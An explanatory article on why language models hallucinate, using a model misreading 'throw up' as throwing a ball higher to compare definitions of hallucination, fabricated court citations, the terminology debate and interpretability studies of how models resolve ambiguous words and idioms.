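# Hallucination in language models: why a model might confuse throwing a ball with throwing up

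## The throwing example and what counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text. They have improved a great deal, but freeCodeCamp (2026) pointed out that even the best of them still hallucinated in mid-2026. The false statements come in the same fluent, confident prose as the true ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer will struggle to tell them apart.

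Suppose a user asks, "What is the difference between throwing a ball and throwing up?" and a model replies that throwing a ball means sending it through the air, whereas throwing up means throwing the ball higher. The reply is grammatical and confident but wrong, because throwing up means vomiting. The mistake isn't random, because "up" very often means higher and a person can throw a ball up. But "throw up" is also a verb-particle construction, a verb plus a short word such as "up" that together can carry a new meaning, in this case one unrelated to balls. Linguists call each distinct meaning of a word or phrase a sense, and an answer that uses the wrong sense is a sense error.

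In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year, and none had the title or the year right. Nobody could misread that question. The models lacked the fact and invented an answer, which is fabrication. People tend to call both misreading and fabrication "hallucination", which hides the fact that a clearer question might fix a misreading but would not help with fabrication.

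### How a model writes a sentence

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token.

Some made-up figures show how the throwing reply could come about. Say the answer has got as far as "Throwing up means", and the model gives 90% to "vomiting", 6% to "throwing" and 4% to "being". If the software draws in exactly those proportions, six replies in every hundred continue with "throwing", and from there "the ball higher" is an easy way to finish. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists this as "snowballing": one poor token spoils the rest, because the later tokens have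 to fit the earlier ones. (A model that writes out some reasoning before its answer has a chance to notice and change course.)

Operators can adjust the draw, usually with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At 0.7 the 6% in the example shrinks to about 2%, and as *T* approaches zero the most likely token wins every time. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis reported 157 tests from August 2020 on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. All but nine of the tests used both temperature zero and a looser setting of 0.7. The looser setting also limited the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, which in the example would leave only "vomiting". Whether a user sees the error can therefore depend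 on settings that are separate from what the model learned. Lowering the temperature doesn't always prevent the error, because if the model ranks "throwing" first, temperature zero produces the false sentence every time.

The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The model's internal numbers, called weights, start out random, so its first predictions are random too. At each token, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments make the model a good predictor. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If "vomiting" comes next, a model that gave it 90% receives a penalty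 of about 0.1, and one that gave it 6% receives about 2.8.

Some next tokens can't be predicted reliably, however long a model trains. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "I went out with my friend Mr." The next word is clearly a surname, but there is no way to tell which one, so the best prediction divides the probability among many surnames, with "Smith" among the most likely.

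Kalai and colleagues think hallucination comes from fitting a model to the distribution of language. In their account, a system that wrote whole paragraphs at once would face the same difficulty, so the word-by-word procedure is not to blame, at least from a statistical point of view. Human speakers also produce one word at a time.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more, as a worksheet would, rather than answer it. Post-training uses example answers and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Several post-training methods reduce hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to guess because of tests that give no credit for "I don't know."

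### Unfaithful, unsupported, false

AI researchers used "hallucination" for a desired result before they used it for a fault. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* traces the word to a 1986 doctoral thesis by Eric Mjolsness and to "face hallucination", the task of producing a detailed picture of a face from a blurry one, where the system was supposed to fill in what the input lacked. In the 2000s, machine translation researchers began to use the word for a failure, and in 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to a small language model that had generated an incorrect citation link.

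Brunello starts the story later, with neural machine translation, where a hallucination was output that read well in the target language but was detached from the sentence it was supposed to translate. That origin explains the otherwise odd definition of a hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model received. Translation and news summarisation programs always have a source, but a chatbot asked only a question about throwing up has none. Much of the confusion in the later literature comes from applying a definition made for tasks with a source to tasks without one.

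Researchers who define hallucination relative to a source text distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In Brunello's example, the source states that apples can be green, yellow or red, and the model answers that they can only be blue. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither states nor implies, such as that all apples are delicious. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true, as when a summary of an article correctly adds the year of an election that the article left undated.

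Kalai and colleagues also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic," but define them differently. Their intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK," DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the word has one. Their extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or outside reality, so the true but unsupported election year doesn't count. Rates of "extrinsic hallucinations" from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same definition.

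Another pair of terms, faithfulness and factuality, separates the two standards. Faithfulness is agreement with a given text, and factuality is agreement with the world. An answer can meet either standard and fail the other. If the supplied page gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, and the model answers 1,083 metres, the answer is both unfaithful to the page and factually wrong. If someone asks who first walked on the Moon without supplying a text, and the model names Yuri Gagarin, the answer is false but faithfulness doesn't apply. Brunello, following a 2023 classification by Huang and colleagues, also includes a category for claims that nobody can verify or refute, such as unicorns roaming Atlantis around 10,000 BC.

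That classification goes further and counts any failure to follow instructions as a faithfulness hallucination. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The model did the wrong task, but its sentence is true. Calling both this reply and an invented legal precedent hallucinations groups together different kinds of error. Brunello concedes that the field has no objective, measurable definition of "hallucination".

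The definition at the head of this section is narrower and excludes many ordinary errors, because the statement has to be false or unsupported and the model has to present it as fact. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as errors that are plausible falsehoods, which rules out a misspelt greeting because it makes no false claim. The boundary is not sharp. When a model gets a sum wrong, it presents a falsehood as fact, but whether to call that a hallucination or just bad arithmetic seems to be largely a matter of taste.

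Repeating a false source is different from inventing a claim. In December 2024, Google's search page presented a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* as real, complete with plot, directors and a release date. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, searched for the film himself and got the same result. He followed the links and found that the details came from a wiki where fans post ideas for films. Willison had called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had done its job of summarising the pages it received. He agreed that it was not a classic case and blamed the larger system, which should have recognised a fan-fiction site. The summary was false but faithful to the page, since fans had invented the details. A model with better knowledge might have caught the problem.

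Lying, which means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive, is a worse description of hallucination. Alexander first meant to call his post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", arguing that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates see it activate features, or patterns of internal activity, related to deception. Friends talked him out of the title, and he settled on the view that the model is giving its real best guess, with very little chance of being right. One of his readers raised a stronger objection in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. Brain-imaging studies have found that neural responses differ between true and false memories even when people vouch equally for both, and those people aren't lying. A deception-like signal inside a model could be similar, so it is some evidence of an internal difference but rather weak evidence of knowing deceit.

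### Invented court cases

Legal citations are the clearest instance of fabrication, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," he wrote in *Mata v. Avianca*, and appeals courts now quote the line to other lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

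A legal citation has a rigid form, with two parties, a volume, a page, a court, and a year. A model can learn this form without having a particular case to put in it. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that models imitate human text, and no human lawyer writes in a brief that he doesn't know the relevant case law. So when a model is writing as a lawyer would and has no precedent available, a made-up one is the closest match to the pattern.

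Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes a few exceptions on his own judgement. The database held 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison first wrote about it, and about 712 by the end of that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

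*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed a hundred suspected and confirmed cases by late October. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a report quoted in the guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Charlotin records, with some amazement, that a plaintiff in a federal court in northern Indiana got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

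Charlotin's categories are useful here because they include false quotations, misrepresented authorities and repealed law as well as fabrication. In one Kentucky case, a lawyer had researched real cases, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The entry for that case lists three fabricated authorities and two misrepresented ones. A look-up tool catches an invented case, but someone has to read the opinion to catch a real case that doesn't support the point. This second kind of error is an intrinsic hallucination.

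Recorded cases fell each quarter in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, a pace that would end the quarter near 200. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the fall. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the count at the end of 2025 was only about 712. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, more than two hundred older cases were added after 2025 ended, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The drop looks too large for late additions to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

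None of these counts is a rate. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, and a study of legal filings gives him some support. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they offer is that humans were already bad at citation. Fabrication is easy to define in law but hard to measure, because a mistyped volume number and an invented case both lead to a page where the case isn't.

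### The quarrel over the word

Plenty of people dislike the word "hallucination", for reasons that don't agree with one another.

The obvious objection to the word "hallucination" is its psychiatric meaning. The standard American diagnostic manual, which Brunello quotes, defines hallucinations as "perception-like experiences that occur without an external stimulus", but a language model answering a question about dissertations isn't perceiving anything. United Nations University objects that the model is making a prediction error, not having a psychotic break. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, makes a subtler and, on the whole, better objection. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his sight, which is nearly always accurate, has failed. A chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, and nothing in that process checks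 for truth, so on this view it never had a working faculty that could fail.

The Scientific American essay proposes "bullshit" instead, roughly in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The term fits the invented dissertations well, but it fits less well with what researchers have found inside the models. According to the essay, there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs to any internal representation. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite work showing that a model's internal activations carry signals that predict whether its answer is accurate. A model with such signals isn't producing text wholly without regard for truth, even if it often fails to use them.

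*On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. It argues that because a single process makes up both true and false answers, "fabricated" doesn't distinguish them, and "hallucination" is the right word for everything a model produces, most of which happens to be correct. This is a fair description of how models work, but the usage is not useful because a term that covers every output can't help anyone count the wrong ones.

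"Confabulation" is the term with the strongest basis in psychology. Patients with certain brain injuries sincerely, and often fluently, fill gaps in memory with invented events. The memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch define the condition as "honest lying". One reader argued for the term in the Astral Codex Ten comments because it requires neither an intention to deceive nor perception, and because cognitive scientists already use it for healthy people who produce an explanation when they don't have one. Another reader mistakenly thought confabulation meant knowing the right answer and giving a different one. The stronger objections were that human confabulation may serve a need to make sense of one's own past, which a model presumably lacks, and that using a gentler word for a product's defect works as a rebranding. Alexander had compared models to confabulating patients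 in an earlier draft but removed the comparison because he couldn't see how training would reward that sort of behaviour.

Alexander kept the exam analogy. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin loses nothing by guessing, and a pupil with no shame could write a whole essay crediting Thomas Edison and citing a historian called John Smith. Alexander argues that models are like that pupil. He thinks "shameless guesses" is a better name than "hallucination", partly because it makes the failure look familiar rather than alien. The analogy explains fabrication well, but its account of training is a bit loose, since pretraining does penalise bad predictions, through the logarithm described above. One of his readers made this point and added that nobody has a clear idea what "penalising guessing" would mean for a system that puts some probability on every token. The incentive he describes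 better fits the later stages of training, where graders mark whole answers right or wrong. The throwing reply also isn't obviously a guess, since a pupil who thinks "throwing up" means "throwing upwards" has misunderstood the question.

Some of this disagreement is about blame. A short post on the networking blog ipSpace, *Worth Reading* (2026), calls "hallucination" a marketing masterstroke because people aren't usually responsible for their hallucinations, whereas everybody knows who is responsible for bullshit. The choice of word may not matter much in court. In June 2026 Willison linked to a comment by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. Schneier and Sanders argued that a company that had hired human writers for the job would have been liable too.

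The most practical complaint about the term "hallucination" concerns its scope. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check claims online, wrote in 2025 that the term had become "nearly worthless". It once meant made-up claims that no known source contained or supported, but people began to use it for any error or imperfect summary. His example was Google's AI mode, which sometimes gave a wrong answer about a photograph because it had accurately summarised misinformation on the web. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, agreed that the term's use had broadened, and he had used it this broadly himself with *Encanto* nine months earlier.

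Caulfield is right that the meaning of "hallucination" has drifted, as shown by the classification that counts a true sentence about Paris as one. But his narrow meaning would leave no common name for the false things a model states as fact, which users have to worry about whatever their origin. It would be better to keep the broad meaning and add narrower terms within it, such as "sense error" and "fabrication".

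### Three routes to one false sentence

The reply about throwing the ball higher passes some of these definitions and fails others.

| Definition of hallucination | Does the throwing reply count? |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful to a supplied source (Brunello's starting definition) | No. The user supplied no source. |
| Contradicts the prompt (Kalai and colleagues, intrinsic) | No. The question doesn't say what throwing up is. |
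| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues, general) | Yes, though it would fool few fluent speakers. |
| Conflicts with known facts (Brunello, factual inconsistency) | Yes. Any dictionary settles it. |
| Made up out of nothing (Caulfield, in Willison) | Doubtful. "Up" really does often mean higher. |

How the reply is classified depends on the prompt. If the user had pasted in a dictionary entry that defines "throw up" as "vomit", the same reply would contradict its source and be an intrinsic hallucination. If the user had asked about throwing a ball and throwing it up, the reply would have been more or less correct.

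The definitions sort the reply by what it conflicts with. They don't reveal how it came about, and there are at least three ways.

The model may have read "throw up" as "throw upwards", because "ball" earlier in the question suggests sport and "up" has an everyday directional meaning. The rest of its answer is competent for that reading. People do something similar with sound. freeCodeCamp invites readers to listen to a football crowd chanting while they read a series of captions, such as "Bart Simpson bouncing" and "Lobsters in motion", and most of them hear new words with each caption, although the recording hasn't changed. If the model did misread the phrase, it may still have all the facts it needs about vomiting, and a few words of context, such as a mention of feeling ill, might be enough to correct the answer.

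The model may instead correctly treat "throw up" as an expression with its own meaning, but have learned too little about that meaning. It then supplies something that sounds likely, and "up" suggests height. This is unlikely for a phrase that appears so often in English text, but much more plausible for a rare idiom or regional slang. In those cases the failure is fabrication, as it was with the dissertation titles. A more plausible example with "throw up" would be a reply that correctly says it means vomiting, then gives a false account of what the stomach does. Extra context about feeling ill would not prevent that error, because the model has already understood the question.

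The last possibility is that the model had the right information but its output didn't match it. In the simplest case, the unlucky draw at 6%, the model gave "vomiting" a much higher probability, but the software happened to pick "throwing" and the rest of the sentence followed from that. There may also be cases in which a signal inside the model indicates that the answer is wrong, but the model outputs it anyway. The activation studies that Kalai and colleagues cite make this plausible, because they show that internal signals can predict accuracy in general. They don't show that a model that produced this particular sentence had the right meaning available.

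The sentence alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but a few more questions would narrow it down. If the same model can correctly explain "he threw up after the boat trip", missing knowledge is no longer a good explanation. The next test is to ask the original question a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation. If the ball goes higher in three of the replies, the fault is probably in the random sampling. If it goes higher in ninety, the model is consistently misreading the phrase in that setting. The conversations have to be fresh because a user who complains that an answer is clearly wrong changes the text that the model is continuing. As one Astral Codex Ten reader noted, a different answer is then likely to come next, whether or not the model had the right one before.

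## How a model picks one meaning of a word or phrase

"Throw up" is easy to misread because it has several unrelated meanings. ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, hosts a corpus-based list of 72 patterns for the verb "throw", many of which don't involve sending an object through the air. People throw parties, tantrums and switches, and potters throw bowls. Four of the patterns are verb-particle constructions with "up". A person can throw up (vomit), throw up a heap of earth, or throw up a career (abandon it), and an inquiry can throw up new questions (make them suddenly appear). If "up" only gives the direction a ball goes, the sentence falls under the ordinary physical sense of "throw".

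Five short phrases show how little "up" settles by itself.

| Phrase | Likely reading | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| threw the ball up | sent it into the air | People throw balls, and "up" follows as a direction |
| threw up the ball | unclear | A juggler probably tossed it, a sick dog probably didn't |
| threw up her lunch | vomited | Lunch is food |
| threw up her hands | raised them in despair | Hands stay attached to their owner |
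| threw up a wall | built it in a hurry | Nobody tosses a wall |

Word order helps a little. A plain direction usually comes after the object, so "threw up the ball" may make a reader think of vomiting sooner than "threw the ball up" does. But the particle in a phrasal verb such as "throw up" can also follow the object. "Threw up her lunch" and "threw her lunch up" mean the same thing, and when the object is "it", only "threw it up" is possible.

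The object is usually the stronger clue to the meaning, which is why the ÚFAL list describes each pattern by the kinds of subject and object it takes. ("Threw up her hands" has no entry of its own, and the nearest one covers a person or animal jerking a body part.) The kind of object doesn't always settle the meaning. The patterns for vomiting and for piling up both allow an object labelled "stuff", so a reader also has to know that people eat lunch but not gravel.

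The same is true of small words in general. Gong, Mu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Prepositions in Context* that in "washed a cup with water", the water is the means of washing. "With" describes the cup instead if the words after it change, as in "washed a cup with a handle", or if the words before it change, as in "asked for a cup with water". Their program used the words to the left, the words to the right and what the two sides had in common. It chose the right sense about 80% of the time on a benchmark of 34 prepositions, compared with 73% when it averaged all the neighbouring words together.

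### One word, many vectors

Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Older systems gave each word a single vector, computed from the words that appeared near it in a large body of text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that one vector per word can't separate unrelated meanings, and that such systems ignore word order. In these systems, the "up" in "throw the ball up" and the "up" in "throw up", meaning vomit, would have the same vector.

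A transformer, the network design behind current models, starts from the same place. It looks up a starting vector for each token, and "up" gets the same one in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

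x(*i*, *l*) = x(*i*, *l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

By the last layer, the vector for "up" contains a good deal about the sentence around it, and it differs from sentence to sentence.

Attention works by matching. From each token's vector, the model computes three others: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for the kind of information a token can supply, and the value for the information itself. To update "up", the model compares the query of "up" with the key of each available token, which gives one matching score per token. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the values together in those proportions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

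Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. M is a mask, explained below. Softmax turns scores into shares by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In "The oysters were off and she threw up", the query of "up" might score 2 against "threw", 1 against "oysters" and 0 against "she" (the scores are invented). If we ignore the other words, these scores give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, which are the shares of the new information in "up" that come from each word. A layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned way of computing queries and keys. One head may mostly link a word to its immediate neighbour, while another links it to something several words back.

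The same function can turn a small preference for one reading into a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the context gives "vomit" a score of 3 and "propel" a score of 1. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*¹ about 2.7, "vomit" gets 88% and "propel" 12%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 10 and 8 would give the same percentages.

The reading a model favors changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Suppose the sentence continues, "She threw up because the", and "fish" has a 10% chance of coming next if she vomited and a 1% chance if she tossed something. If the model gives vomiting 88% and tossing 12%, "fish" has about a 9% chance overall. If those shares are reversed, it has about a 2% chance.

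Saying that a model "picks" one meaning is a simplification. A transformer represents the possible meanings of a word or phrase as patterns spread across its vectors, not as a list of dictionary senses with a score for each. It computes explicit probabilities only at the end, for tokens.

### Why "up" can't wait for "lunch"

The mask M in the formula sets the weight of every later token to zero, because the model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone. A token's vectors therefore never change once the model has computed them. The vector for "up" is identical in "She threw up her lunch" and "She threw up her hands", because the model computes it without using the words that follow. In the first sentence, "lunch" attends back to "threw" and "up", and its vector reflects the meaning of the whole phrase.

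In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that link an ambiguous word to the clue to its meaning. They had to leave ambiguous verbs out of their main test because the clue came after the verb, as in "broke the promise". They instead used nouns such as "lamb", which is an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for "lamb" in pairs of such sentences and compared it with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

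In the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters (the adjustable weights), one head placed on average 76% of its attention on the clue. But when the clue was farther away, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head mostly attended to "of", so it was largely following the previous word. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". A model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the clue at a distance, and some did so whether the clue was a noun or a verb.

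Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads by setting their query and key weights to zero. This made the small model's vectors match human judgements less well, and the drop was larger than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the larger model the drop was about thirty times smaller, and it had disappeared by the final layer. They attribute this to several heads doing overlapping work. That seems a fair explanation, so it is probably a mistake to look for a single part of a large model that picks the meaning of "throw up".

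### Recognising a verb-particle construction

*Still a Pain in the Neck* (Shwartz and Dagan, 2019) tested whether context-dependent vectors help with phrases like "throw up". It used 1,348 sentences from the British National Corpus, each containing a verb followed by a preposition. The task was to decide whether the pair was a verb-particle construction, as in "suited to take on the responsibility", where the verb is "take on" rather than "take". The sentences covered 23 phrasal verbs formed from take, make, have, get, do and give, but none formed from throw. Shwartz and Dagan trained small classifiers on top of each kind of vector and tested them on 220 sentences whose verbs hadn't appeared in training.

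| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the training sentences | 23.6% |
| One fixed vector per word | 60.5% |
| Vectors that depend on context | 90.0% |
| People | 93.8% |

The 23.6% baseline makes the classifiers look better than they were. On a yes-or-no task, a baseline that always gives the more common answer from training can score that low only if that answer was the rarer one in the test. Always giving the opposite answer would have scored at least 76%. Compared with that, the fixed vectors did badly and the context-dependent ones did well, though not as well as the table suggests. The best classifier used BERT, a Google model that reads the words on both sides at once, so it can use a later word such as "lunch" to interpret the words before it.

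Models can detect that a phrase isn't literal more easily than they can work out what it means. Shwartz and Dagan also had the models suggest replacements for words in non-literal phrases. For "oil" in "snake oil salesman", the suggestions included "egg" and "skin", which fit a real snake. Similarly, a model could detect that "throw up" doesn't involve throwing anything and still fail to link it to vomiting.

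Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, studied the vector for "up" in OLMo-3 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained a classifier to tell the plain preposition, as in "up the hill", from other words in the same sentences, then applied it to "up" in 4,081 combinations of a verb and "up", such as "pick up". The more frequent the phrase, and the more predictable "up" was after that verb, the less the vector for "up" resembled the plain preposition. The difference grew in later layers.

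At the last layer, the classifier's average score was 8.25 on a log-odds scale. It fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation increase in frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability. The drop is clear but modest, since at one standard deviation above average predictability, the odds are still about 250 to one that the token is "up" rather than another word.

Houghton and colleagues conclude that the models store common phrases as wholes. To address the alternative explanation, that "up" just means something different in those phrases, they retrained the classifier with words such as "cup" and "puppy" among its examples of "up". The effect of frequency remained, but the effect of predictability became inconsistent in the three smallest models. The check also doesn't fully rule out the alternative, because half of the examples of "up" were still plain prepositions.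 The two explanations have much the same implication for the throwing question: in a familiar phrase, "up" carries less of its everyday directional meaning, though it never loses it completely.

### Two readings inside one model

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that interfered with parts of a working model to see where an idiom's figurative and literal readings come from. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, and the main ones were repeated on three others with up to eight billion.

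Researchers chose 245 idioms that people had rated as plausible when taken literally, and put each into a sentence that stops just before the word that would reveal its meaning. The template was "X (would) IDIOM because X was", followed by "so", "too", "a" or "the". For example, "He would kick the bucket because he was so" can continue with "old" or "sick" if the phrase means dying, and with "angry" or "mad" if it means kicking a container.

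To get lists of such words, Oh and colleagues had a much larger Llama model paraphrase each idiom figuratively and literally, for example "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They kept the 20 tokens most strongly associated with each paraphrase relative to the other. A sentence's figurative score is the total probability that the small model gives to the 20 figurative tokens, and its literal score is the total for the 20 literal tokens. The lists are rather noisy. For "They let him off the hook because he was a", the literal list contains "fish", but also "criminal" and "thief".

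They mainly used knockouts, which replace the output of one attention or MLP step at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. This removes whatever was particular to that idiom. Knockouts in the first four layers lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. Knocking out the second layer's attention step, for example, lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. After the first few layers, knockouts at those tokens had almost no effect. Knockouts affected the paraphrases less, except in the very first layer, where they affected every sentence. The early layers therefore seem to treat idioms specially, retrieving the figurative meaning and suppressing the literal one.

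In the reverse experiment, Oh and colleagues recorded the output of the early MLP steps and of 20 attention heads while the model processed an idiom, then copied it into the model while it processed the literal paraphrase. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying the output of randomly chosen parts changed either score by less than 0.01. The changes varied widely between idioms, though, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

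The model keeps the literal meaning even after its early layers have retrieved the figurative one. At the word "because", right after the idiom, the model's vectors resemble the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one from about the fifth layer on. Inserting the figurative paraphrase's vector at that position raised the figurative score by up to 0.17. Inserting the literal one raised the literal score by up to 0.13 and cut the figurative score by 0.10. The model therefore uses the position of "because" to pass on the idiom's meaning, mainly the figurative reading.

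The idiom also affects the end of the sentence by a direct route. To isolate this route, Oh and colleagues replaced the vectors at the idiom but restored the original vector at "because". Figurative replacements lowered the literal score by as much as 0.25, while literal replacements lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. So the direct route mostly carries the literal reading, and both readings are still available when the model picks the next word.

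The researchers then put a sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests the figurative meaning, death, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests the literal one, a kick. After a figurative context, knocking out early MLP steps cut the figurative score by up to 0.62, roughly as expected when context and idiom agree. After a literal context, it still cut the figurative score by up to 0.33, so the model was retrieving the idiomatic meaning even when the context made it wrong.

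Slightly later layers pulled the reading back towards the context. After a literal context, knocking out attention in layers 3 to 7 (counting from zero) raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one. Oh and colleagues also kept the idiom's queries the same but swapped in keys and values from the opposite context. The reading shifted towards that context, mostly in layers 2 to 6.

One limitation, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge, is that disabling part of a model puts it in a state that training did not prepare it for. Another is that sorting every answer into "figurative" or "literal" obscures cases where an idiom has several figurative meanings. They also kept only those context examples in which the context moved the model in the right direction, so the results describe how disambiguation succeeds more than how it fails. Still, the findings fit the throwing reply quite well.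 If "throw up" behaves like these idioms, a model may retrieve "vomit" early and still carry "throw" plus "upwards" along another route, and that literal meaning could resurface if something in the context favours it.

### When the clue arrives too late

Context can also fail to determine a word's meaning because the model uses it too late. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) begins with a mistake by Google's Gemini. A user said that John was going fishing and that he walked over to the bank. Gemini's first reply treated this as a river bank, but when the user then asked about a cash machine, Gemini treated the same bank as a financial institution.

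Lepori and colleagues explain such errors as a race between two processes that run layer by layer. Some attention heads add information from "fishing" to "bank", while others add information from "bank" to the question. If the question picks up information from "bank" before "bank" has picked up enough from "fishing", the model bases its answer on an incomplete interpretation of "bank".

To test this, the researchers took 20 ambiguous words and wrote a clue for each of two senses, such as "I am holding a fishing rod" for the river sense of "bank". They asked a yes-or-no question about each sense and padded the prompt with up to five irrelevant sentences. The padding made Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, much worse at the questions. Accuracy fell when they blocked attention to the clue and rose when they blocked attention to the padding. Both interventions mattered only in roughly the first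 half of the layers. After that, the answer was in effect fixed, and a better reading of "bank" would not have changed it.

A model can avoid part of this problem by writing "throwing up means vomiting" before it compares the phrase with throwing a ball. The meaning is then in the text, so the model can use it from the first layer when processing every later token.

### Yellow and the school bus

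Context helps a model pick the right meaning, but it can also mislead the model, because attention brings in associations whether or not they are relevant. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". For a man who liked koalas, it gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. The researchers called this semantic leakage: an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer more than it should.

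The test used 109 prompts of this kind, each paired with a control that left out the suggestive word, such as "His favorite food is" with no mention of koalas. Each pair was scored by which continuation was closer in meaning to that word. A prompt scores 1 if its continuation is closer, 0 if the control's is closer and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score as a percentage, and a model with no leakage should get about 50%.

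All 13 models leaked, at rates from 61% to 86% across the models and three automatic measures of similarity. Human judgments gave a slightly lower rate for one Llama model, 67% compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The leak rate measures how often an answer leans towards the irrelevant word, not how far, so an answer can count as a leak without being absurd. Llama models that had been through post-training generally leaked more than the versions without it. Lower temperatures also tended to increase leakage in the Llama models, so random sampling alone doesn't explain it.

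Some of the prompts contained idioms, and the literal meanings of their words affected the text that followed. After a sentence about a woman who got cold feet before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she stayed home the next day with a hurt ankle. When someone in a story gave a project the green light, GPT-3.5 made the invitation envelopes bright green. The models may have understood both idioms, but the literal meaning was still available to influence a later word, as one would expect from the direct route in the idiom study.

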